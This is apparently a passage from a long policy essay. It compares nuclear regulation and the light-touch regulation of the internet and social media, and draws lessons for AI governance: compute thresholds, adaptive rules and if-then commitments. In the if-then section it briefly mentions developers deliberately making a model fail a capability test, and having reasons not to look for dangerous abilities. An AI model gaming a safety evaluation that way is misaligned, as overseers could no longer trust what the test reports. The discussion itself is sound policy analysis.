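The same data include two model plants that entered service in 1987. The one representing typical experience cost $2.5 billion and took 98 months, and the one representing better experience cost $1.5 billion and took 72 months. The NRC regulated both, so strict rules alone can't explain the 74% gap in cost, though it may have demanded more changes at some plants than others. Forsyth and colleagues' model attributes 36% of the cost of rework to the regulator, or roughly a sixth of the total gap. This share depends on their assumption that the regulator caused all the rework due to unfinished designs. An earlier government study found that costs were 35% lower where the utility managed construction itself, which suggests that management mattered a great deal.

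Coal plants had similar problems. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) lists falling productivity and longer construction times among the reasons they became more expensive to build. Pollution controls also contributed, so regulation was partly responsible there too.

Construction costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and sometimes fell. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), and found "no inherent cost escalation trend". Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016) that the study excluded interest and ignored problems with the French data.

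The objection about interest matters because regulators often raise costs through delay. If a company spends $1 billion evenly over five years and pays 8% interest, the finished plant costs about $1.2 billion. If the same work takes twelve years, the plant costs more than $1.6 billion. Figures without interest would be the same for both plants, so they can leave out part of the cost of delay, whether the regulator or the builder caused it.

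South Korea and France both standardised their reactors. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) reports that South Korea consistently built its standard reactor in five to six years, with clearly defined responsibilities for each part of the work. In France, a single state-owned utility ordered long series of nearly identical reactors. American utilities had committed to light-water reactors but kept ordering different versions, so they had the drawbacks of lock-in without all the savings from standardisation.

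This complicates Collingridge's advice to keep options open, since the countries that committed most firmly to one design seem to have built it more cheaply. But standardisation also means that the same fault can affect many reactors. In 2022, corrosion problems kept about a dozen French reactors shut at once.

### Few deaths, and possibly too much caution

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson counts nuclear power's safety record as a success for built-in precaution. Three Mile Island released too little radiation for any deaths to be projected. The 1986 Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union killed about 35 people soon afterward, and he cites a projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. American coal power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010, more than three times Chernobyl's projected total.

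Parson gives a projection of almost no radiation deaths from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, but about fifty deaths from the evacuation. Japanese officials have since linked more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, so the attempt to protect people from radiation probably did more harm than the radiation itself. But death counts don't reflect the loss of the abandoned towns. Parson considers the most serious unresolved risks to be nuclear waste and the theft of material for weapons.

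He accepts that the system may contain too much precaution. If strict rules led utilities to burn coal instead of building reactors, the rules caused deaths. The number of deaths depends on how many plants were cancelled because of the rules, which is again a dispute about costs.

### Loosening the rules

American reactor rules became tied to the dominant design. For example, the emergency-cooling rule that followed the experiments of 1970 and 1971 applies only to light-water reactors. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit other reactor types, but gave it until the end of 2027. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

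In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC eighteen months to revise its regulations. The agency completed the first major change to its reactor rules under the order seventeen months later, in October 2026, according to its announcement in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). The new rule lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the agency had published a far more ambitious, 553-page proposal only that summer.

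Loosening the rules was therefore slow even though Congress and the president supported it. Some of the delay was useful, because the NRC received 136 comments on the October rule and clarified it in response. That rule took less than seven months from proposal to completion, so a small change need not take years.

The correction could also go too far. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging nuclear power, which sounds like the AEC's old dual role of promoting and regulating the industry. In November the NRC narrowed the work of the advisory committee that had doubted the Detroit reactor. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on important safety issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy"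 technologies. In the 1960s the committee was the first to warn that a molten core might escape from a larger version of a familiar reactor, a design that might not have seemed novel.

### The hazard and the design

The four questions have different answers for the radiation hazard and for the reactor design. In 1954 scientists knew that radiation was dangerous and could write sensible exposure limits. They did not know how a large reactor would behave or which type would be cheapest. Control was highly concentrated, because the government owned the fuel and two companies soon dominated the market. Officials could revise the safety rules and often tightened them, but nobody had a similar procedure for reconsidering the choice of light-water reactors.

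Delaying radiation limits would also have had different consequences from delaying larger plants. Without early limits, workers would have suffered avoidable harm. If the AEC had held new plants to a modest size until a few had run for several years, the main harm would have been more coal smoke in the meantime, and utilities would have made fewer expensive changes to half-built plants. The government could have controlled the hazard early and still delayed its commitment to a design.

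### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most capable AI systems. The United Nations founded the IAEA in 1957, and the agency's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In return, those countries get help with civilian nuclear technology. A similar bargain for AI might offer access to advanced chips in exchange for inspections.

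The comparison with AI is weakest on what inspectors would count. They can weigh uranium and seal its container, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them and leave the original intact. Chips are a closer equivalent to uranium, though counting them does not show what a model can do. The IAEA does not license power stations, so it is not a precedent for an international body that approves AI models. Its inspections took decades to develop, and inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

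Opponents of AI regulation cite nuclear power as a warning. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in October 2023 that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He is right that excessive caution can lead to deaths, and the NRC's slow reforms support the fear that strict rules will outlast the reasons for them. But American nuclear power also suffered because its regulator began by promoting it, and because utilities ordered huge plants before anyone had experience running plants of that size.

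Nuclear plants are also unusually vulnerable to new rules. A half-built reactor earns nothing while its owner pays interest, and a rule change may force the owner to tear out finished work. An AI company can meet a new requirement in its next model and keep selling its current model until then. A long pause would be more like the nuclear case, because it would leave expensive data centres idle.

The way nuclear rules became tied to light-water reactors is a better warning for AI lawmakers. Compute thresholds are likewise tied to one way of improving models, as Leicht complained about the AI Act. The AEC's history is also a warning about who enforces the rules. The American government now buys AI for the Pentagon, wants American companies to beat Chinese ones and has ordered a company to withdraw its models. An official with all three responsibilities may find it as hard to refuse a favoured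 project as the AEC did in 1956.

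## The lightly regulated internet and the regret over social media

American officials treated the young internet in almost the opposite way from nuclear power. In the 1990s Congress protected websites from many lawsuits, the White House told federal departments to hold back from regulating, and the Commerce Department handed the internet's naming system to a private body. By 2023 many senators thought this restraint had been a mistake, at least for social media, and cited that mistake as a reason to regulate AI early.

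### Holding back in the 1990s

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy removed other messages it found offensive. A service that never checked messages would have been safer in court. Congress changed this in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its central sentence states that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else supplied (U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*). A victim of libel can still sue the person who wrote it, but usually not the site that carried it.

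Section 230 was an early rule with a large effect, although people often describe it as an absence of regulation. Eight years before Facebook existed, it removed much of the threat of liability, which is the usual way of dealing with harms that nobody foresaw. It also proved hard to change, and by March 2024 Congress had amended it only twice. The 1998 amendment required services to tell customers about parental controls, and the 2018 one exposed websites to more lawsuits and prosecutions over sex trafficking. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the trafficking offence created in 2018 only once.

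The 1996 Act also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck that part down in June 1997 because it also limited what adults could say to one another.

A few days later, the Clinton White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which made restraint a general policy. The framework said that the private sector should lead, governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions, and any law should be simple, predictable and consistent across borders. Officials argued that business models were changing so fast that rules would probably be out of date before they took effect, especially rules tied to one technology. They preferred to monitor electronic payment experiments case by case, and accepted that they might later have to step in to protect consumers. President Clinton directed every federal agency to follow the framework's principles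 (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

The framework did recommend early action in some areas. It called on governments to rule out internet tariffs quickly, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs", which is the power problem applied to a rule instead of a technology. It also supported new copyright treaties. Early action therefore went to exporters and copyright owners, who were already well organised. A later progress report by the Clinton administration called the principles durable and flexible, but the administration was judging its own work, and social media had barely begun.

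The third decision concerned internet names. In 1998 the Commerce Department gave ICANN, a new non-profit corporation in California, the job of keeping the master list that determines, for example, which company runs addresses ending in .com. The department kept a contract with ICANN and the power to approve changes to the list. It had planned to withdraw by 2000 but did not do so until 2016. This was much closer to a corrigible decision than Section 230 was, because the government could have given the work to someone else if ICANN had done it badly.

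ICANN is a limited precedent for AI, though. Its authority depends on everyone needing the same list, and AI developers do not share anything like that. ICANN also has little to do with what people post, which drew most of the later complaints.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Six months after the launch of ChatGPT, a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI head Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and "failed to seize that moment", and that it now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real".

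Richard Durbin, the chairman of the full committee, recalled that the government had wanted to give online platforms breathing space and see what happened. He said the results included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. He also said Congress had freed the industry from liability "for a period of time", but Section 230 has no end date. If it had one, the companies would have had to win a vote in Congress to keep their protection.

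Senator Lindsey Graham described a mother who complained three times that users of an app were bullying her child, got no answer, and could not sue the company after the child killed herself. Senator Chris Coons said Congress must not be as late with AI, though he admitted that nobody fully understood the harm social media had done. Marcus agreed that governments had acted too slowly and that many bad decisions "got locked in".

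Altman shared Durbin's unhappiness with the outcome but rejected the comparison, telling the senators that "this is not social media". Montgomery wanted rules for risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. According to a rush transcript by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might still regulate it enthusiastically, in a way that could hurt the technology.

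Blumenthal kept returning to the comparison. In July he said the mistake on social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In September he added that AI would be even harder to contain once it was released, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

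Campaigners had used the argument before the senators did. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, writing in the *New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, described social media, where algorithms choose what each user sees, as humanity's first contact with AI, and said that humanity had lost. The argument also reached the United Nations, where Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in July that people now used platforms built for human connection to undermine elections and incite violence.

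The argument has five premises.

1. Social media did serious harm.
2. Governments could have foreseen that harm in time.
3. Early rules would have reduced it.
4. Delay made social media harder to control.
5. AI resembles social media in these respects.

### How much harm social media did

Some of the harm is undisputed. The FBI counted at least 12,600 young victims of online sexual blackmail between October 2021 and March 2023, most of them boys, and linked at least 20 suicides to the crime.

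Researchers disagree about whether ordinary social media use has damaged the mental health of a generation. In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. Smartphones and Instagram spread over the same decade, but many other things also changed, so the timing alone does not establish that they caused the increase.

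In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. That is a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected in 2022 that this figure combined social media with television, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A 2024 review of 143 studies by Luisa Fassi and colleagues found correlations near the bottom of that range. These correlations don't establish that technology use lowers well-being, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

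Facebook's early rollout provides better evidence of causation. The site opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had just gained access with those at other colleges who had not. They reported in 2022 that access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

Even a shift that small can affect many people when it applies to a whole population. Suppose 10% of students would have had a serious problem even without Facebook. If mental health follows a bell curve and everyone's gets worse by 0.085 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11.6%, or 16,000 more students in every million. The result may not apply to today's teenagers, because the students were mostly adults and used a website with no phone app.

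Experiments in which people give up social media have also found small effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election, which improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed very short experiments, in which people may suffer something like withdrawal, with longer ones that tended to show a benefit.

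Official reviews in 2023 also differed in emphasis. A week after the Senate hearing, the US Surgeon General warned that teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media faced double the risk of poor mental health. In December the National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to assess the evidence. Nearly all accepted that heavy use is correlated with attention problems and addictive behaviour, but the panel called the evidence for age limits preliminary.

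The first premise is therefore true of exploitation and blackmail, and probably of some heavy users, but nobody has proved a large average effect. Durbin and Graham mostly used examples that are fairly hard to dispute, exploitation and bullying. Later laws that keep all younger teenagers off social media depend more on the disputed claim that the average effect is large.

### What people could have known, and when

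Politicians worried about social media early. In July 2006, when MySpace was the leading site, the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networks, mainly to protect children from sexual predators. The Senate never passed it. Like the speed limits that British MPs wanted for cars in 1908, the bill addressed a real danger but not the one that later worried people most. It would also have had little effect on teenagers with a computer at home, and even less on those with smartphones.

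Nobody in that debate could have cited a rise in teenage depression, because the sharp increase came after about 2011. Facebook passed a billion users in October 2012 and had two billion by around 2017, when psychologists were arguing publicly about smartphones and depression.

Some of this ignorance was avoidable. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used student health surveys that ended in 2008, so somebody could have done their study more than a decade earlier. Companies also kept evidence to themselves. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents showing that the company had surveyed teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies. About a third of them said Instagram made them feel worse. Their opinions do not prove that Instagram caused the harm, but they would have helped outside researchers decide what to study.

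Activists in Myanmar began warning Facebook in about 2013, early enough for it to act, that people were using it to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country in 2017, and Facebook admitted the following year that it had not done enough. A duty to investigate and answer such warnings might have helped, though an American law about teenagers would not have.

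The second premise is thus only partly true. A government in 2006 could not have foreseen the argument over teenage depression, but it could have arranged to learn about social media's effects much sooner.

### What early rules would have done

Congress did pass one early rule for children, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Most social networks avoided the expense of getting consent by banning children under 13, and children got round the ban by lying about their age. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, 55% of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and most of those parents had helped to create it. The law was written for websites that collected children's details, but it also made 13 the standard minimum age for social networks,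 which were a very different product.

Under a European Union directive of 2000, a company that hosted illegal material lost its legal protection if it knew about the material and failed to remove it quickly. This rule was stricter than Section 230 and came four years before Facebook. European teenagers still used the same apps as American teenagers and had much the same problems, because most of what worries parents about social media is legal. Stricter liability might have helped in cases like the one Graham described, in which a company ignored repeated complaints, but it would not have changed how much time teenagers spent online.

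Critics of early rules also point to the benefits of restraint. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that Section 230 and similar protections were a major reason the leading internet companies grew up in the United States. A start-up that had to check every post for libel might never have opened. Users also value the services these companies built. In a 2019 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month.

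A strict rule in 2005 might also have protected established companies from newer competitors. News Corporation bought MySpace that year for $580 million and could have afforded lawyers and moderators, while Facebook was a year-old company run by students. There is some evidence of this effect from the EU's 2018 privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% shortly after the law took effect, and that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated, mainly to Google's benefit.

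Both objections apply to some rules more than others. Start-ups would have found it hard to screen every post, but a duty to answer complaints about a threatened child, or to give researchers data once a site had ten million users, would have cost a small company little. The third premise is plausible for rules like these, which would have revealed some harms sooner and reduced a few. It is much less plausible for a broad early restriction, which would probably have covered chat rooms and predators but not the design of the news feed.

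### Late controls on social media

Governments eventually passed much stronger laws. The dates below run from the first detailed official proposal.

| Law | Proposed | Main duties began | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | August 2023 for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | April 2019 | March 2025 for illegal content, July 2025 for children's safety | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
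| Australia's under-16 ban | November 2024 | December 2025 | A$49.5 million |

The European law makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, and give data to researchers. It has worked quickly at least once. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok stopped them within days. By August it had made a binding promise to keep them out of the EU. But the feature was only weeks old, so hardly anyone depended on it.

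Older and more profitable features have taken longer. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act only in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million over misleading blue ticks and a lack of openness about advertising and data. Later that month the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. European officials enforcing these rules must now deal with the American government as well as the companies.

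Britain's law made pornography sites check users' ages from July 2025. Downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, immediately surged, and Pornhub's owner later said its British traffic had fallen by 77%. Those figures don't distinguish children who stopped watching from people of any age who used a VPN or moved to sites that ignored the law. Some small hobby forums closed or blocked British visitors because their volunteers could not manage the legal risk, which supports the critics' point about small organisations.

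Australia's law is the strictest of these and has the best early evidence. Large platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Neither children nor parents face penalties, as the CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* explains. Within about five weeks, the platforms had closed or restricted 4.7 million accounts, according to the government. This exceeds the number of Australians aged 10 to 15 because many children had several accounts.

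Most children kept using social media despite the ban. The share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth in three months, from 52.4% to 42.1% (Sinha, 2026, *Most Australian under-16s' social media accounts unaffected by ban, regulator says*). FBC News (2026) reports that more than eight in ten were still using social media and that most 10- to 15-year-olds used it as often as before. Their parents had become less aware of what they were doing. These findings come from *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by eSafety, the online safety regulator. Internet Retailing quotes eSafety as saying that the platforms' ineffective age checks were the "primary reason" for the limited effect.

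An independent study that followed 408 adolescents found much the same, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The researchers, from the University of Newcastle in Australia, found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, so the ban may have prevented an increase, although the sample is too small to be sure.

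The Australian government responded in June 2026 by proposing to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and to let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). In October the communications minister said Australia would sue over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, according to *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026), a report in The News International.

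Nobody yet knows whether Australia's social media ban improves children's mental health. eSafety, the regulator, says it is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and its *Social media age restrictions evaluation* lists well-being among the results still to come. Many countries want to copy the ban despite growing evidence that it has had little effect, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026). Collingridge expected governments to understand a technology's harms by the time it became difficult to control, but two decades after Facebook opened to the public, they are still legislating without that knowledge.

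### Whether delay was the cause

These results fit the fourth premise, that delay made control harder, but some of the difficulty would have existed no matter when regulators acted. Websites in 2005 had no reliable way to check a child's age, and children were already lying about it.

Delay does explain why it is hard for one child to leave social media. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average student wanted $59 if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave at once. Many of them used the app mainly because their friends did. In 2005, few teenagers would have lost contact with friends by staying off social media. A ban that removed nearly everyone at once might solve this problem, but the Australian ban has left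 most of a child's friends online.

Money has also entrenched the platforms. Researchers at Harvard estimated that the largest ones earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American minors in 2022, which gives them a strong reason to resist regulation, and Meta and others already have lobbying power in Washington. The Senate passed a children's safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it died in the House. The Constitution is another obstacle, but acting earlier would not have avoided it, since the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rule in 1997.

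American courts have gone further than Congress. Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, schools and states, have sued the platforms over design features such as endless scrolling rather than users' posts, partly to avoid Section 230. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Meta disputed both verdicts. The larger sum is less than Meta's daily revenue, but a series of such losses could push the company to change its designs.

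The competition case over Facebook's purchase of Instagram shows how hard it can be to judge whether a regulator acted too late. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook (now Meta) buy Instagram in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees. It sued to undo the purchase in 2020 and lost in November 2025, because the judge found that Meta now had to compete with TikTok and YouTube. Supporters of early action can say that the commission missed its chance, and critics can reply that the market solved the problem before the case was decided.

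### 1996 and 2012

The answers to the four questions about a precedent depend on the date. In 1996 people knew almost nothing about social media, and control was spread across many small services. Waiting did little harm at first. The serious mistake was to grant Section 230's protection without setting a date to review it, because Congress then found the protection very hard to revise.

By about 2012 control was far more concentrated, and a handful of companies ran the main platforms and could change them for everyone overnight. Researchers could have had good data if anyone had made the companies share it, and most teenagers did not yet have smartphones. Officials still had several options that they later lost, including the chance to block the Instagram purchase. Waiting from then on probably did much more harm, although the dispute over mental health makes the amount uncertain. The best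 time to act on social media may therefore have been a period of a few years between the industry's start and 2023, when it was large enough to study but not yet fully entrenched. That period is easier to recognize now than it was at the time.

### Which kinds of AI harm resemble it

Social media harms people through mass use, and Gans argued that laboratory tests tend to miss harms of this kind. Developers can often find a dangerous ability in an AI model before release, such as helping someone make a pathogen, but after release one user may be enough to cause a disaster. A government therefore has a better chance of finding the danger early than it had with social media, but less time to respond once the model is out.

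At the hearing the two kinds of harm became confused. The senators' regrets were mostly about children, bullying and elections, but Altman proposed licensing the most powerful models, which would not protect children from bullying. According to Hendrix, he suggested an adjustable compute threshold, though he would have preferred to define the models by abilities such as designing new biological agents. The history of social media supports watching how people use AI and reviewing any legal protection that companies receive. It is much less useful for deciding whether to restrict frontier models before release, for which recombinant DNA is a closer precedent.

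Consumer chatbots are more like social media. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked about AI that learns how to hold each person's attention. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and would be glad if people used ChatGPT less, because the company was short of chips. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. The company's incentives had changed in under three years, while it was gaining hundreds of millions of users, so Altman's assurance was no substitute for a rule.

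Chatbot companies start with less legal protection than the platforms had. Section 230 covers information that someone else provided, and the law counts anyone who helps create information, even "in part", as a provider of it. At the hearing, Marcus made the same distinction between reproducing content and generating it, and Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The lawsuit came less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the first jury verdict against Facebook's owner over a young user's addiction came 22 years after Facebook began.

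## Rules designed to be revised

Congress passed Section 230 without setting a date to review it, and NIH issued its first DNA guidelines without a procedure for changing them. Lawmakers can avoid both mistakes by writing adaptive rules, which state in advance when and how officials will review, tighten, loosen or end them.

Some rules look adaptive but aren't. A duty to take "reasonable care" is vague enough to cover technologies not yet invented, because courts decide case by case what it requires, but nobody has to check whether it does any good. A weak rule, such as a duty to file a short form, costs companies little and may survive for decades after people stop reading the forms. Legislators can also amend any law if they have the votes, so an amendment doesn't show that they planned for one. An adaptive rule may be strict, such as a ban that ends after two years unless a regulator finds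 evidence for keeping it.

### Six devices and their weaknesses

The simplest device is a scheduled review, which sets a date by which officials must reconsider a rule. The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs amending. Officials may miss such a deadline or write a report that leads to no changes.

A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule ends unless they renew it. But renewal can become routine, as it has with the American cap on nuclear liability. A deadlocked legislature may also let a useful rule lapse without deciding to.

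Legislators can instead delegate the power to change details of a law, such as a number. In the EU, the Commission can make such changes through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is much faster than passing a new law, but the Commission has to choose to use the power.

A legislature can also write a general duty into law and leave the details to a code of practice. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code from July 2025 describes how. Experts can rewrite a code faster than a parliament can rewrite a law. But companies do not have to sign it, and Meta refused. In a 2026 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, EU legislators described such codes as having "limited legal effect".

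In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, usually on a small scale. The regulator can see how the product behaves before deciding what to require of everyone. The European Commission proposed an EU-level AI sandbox from 2028, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. Companies volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators may mostly see products whose makers expect them to do well. A small trial also can't reveal harms that depend on mass use, as many of social media's harms did.

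An if-then commitment requires a safeguard once a test shows that a model has a given ability. For example, a developer might have to protect a model's weights from theft by foreign spies once the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Nobody has to predict when that will happen, which removes part of the information problem.

Leicht sees two problems with if-then laws besides the risk that developers make a model fail the test on purpose. Companies cannot plan for a vague condition, such as the judgement of an expert panel, and a politician gets little credit for a law that may do nothing for years. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, companies have a reason not to look for one. A government could weaken that incentive by requiring the tests in every case and having outsiders run them.

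### Five programmes out of thirty-two

Governments often promise to revise their rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) checked how often American agencies had done so. They looked for programmes in which the agency had committed in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and somebody made a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review.

McCray and colleagues collected 32 federal initiatives for revising rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment, and only five met both conditions. More than half failed an earlier check of whether the initiative had happened and changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others gathered evidence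 but changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for instance, published studies on how its old rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result.

The survey was exploratory and other cases may exist, so five out of 32 can't be read as a success rate for American regulation. But the researchers had asked lawyers and officials for promising examples, so the rate in a random sample would probably have been lower. The problem has persisted. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, report that every president since the 1970s had called for reviews of existing rules and that progress had been slow. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the goals of these reviews and the institutions that carry them out.

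The five programmes covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air pollution programme was the most developed. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind its main air standards every five years. The EPA often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. But it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The EPA showed that officials can tighten a rule once people are used to a looser one, a question that NIH's experience had left open.

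The EPA even changed which airborne particles it measured. Its early standard covered particles of all sizes, because officials worried about visible black smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Estimates cited by McCray and colleagues imply that controlling particles produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. The figure is very uncertain, but it suggests the reviews were well worth their cost.

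In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided on the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while another agency certifies the aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics said the government had resisted the board's advice. Funding also mattered. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme on particles, timed to inform the coming reviews, whereas the regular reviews of human nutrition standards stopped when their core funding ended.

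No agency had enthusiastically promoted such a system. Officials worried about seeming to flip-flop, and some said they lacked the resources to re-examine old rules while writing new ones. McCray and colleagues found that the push usually came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) recommends that agencies sometimes go further and design a rule so that they can test whether it works. An AI regulator could introduce a duty for some developers a year before others and compare the results, but with so few frontier developers, it would be hard to separate the rule's effect from other differences between them.

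### An ageing number

Compute thresholds are a good test of whether governments revise AI rules in practice, because the lawmakers who set them expected the numbers to go out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why lawmakers chose computation. Models improved fairly predictably as developers put more computation into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Officials could track the scarce chips and large amounts of energy that pretraining needed, and only a few rich companies could afford it at the largest scale. A developer can also estimate the number of operations before training begins, when there is no model to test.

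Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply only until the Commerce Secretary chose a better definition. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission must amend this threshold by delegated act "when necessary". It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

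Developers soon began improving models in ways that the thresholds did not capture. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through a problem before answering. Such a model does better when it uses more computation to answer, and that computation takes place after training, so it does not count towards either threshold. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming.

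A rough calculation shows how o1-mini might have escaped the rules. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Microsoft research suggesting, perhaps mistakenly, that o1-mini has 100 billion parameters. Caputo puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With these figures, pretraining would have taken

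6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This is just below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. But Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that later stages of training made up 10% to 20% of the total by 2025. Including those stages would bring the total to between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25, so the model's classification as a systemic risk could depend on whether they are counted.

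Distillation makes it harder to measure the computation behind a model. A developer has a large model produce answers and then trains a small model to imitate them, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. DeepSeek published several small models made this way in January 2025. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, include the computation used to generate such training data in the total, but don't make clear whether to include the much larger amount used to train the original model.

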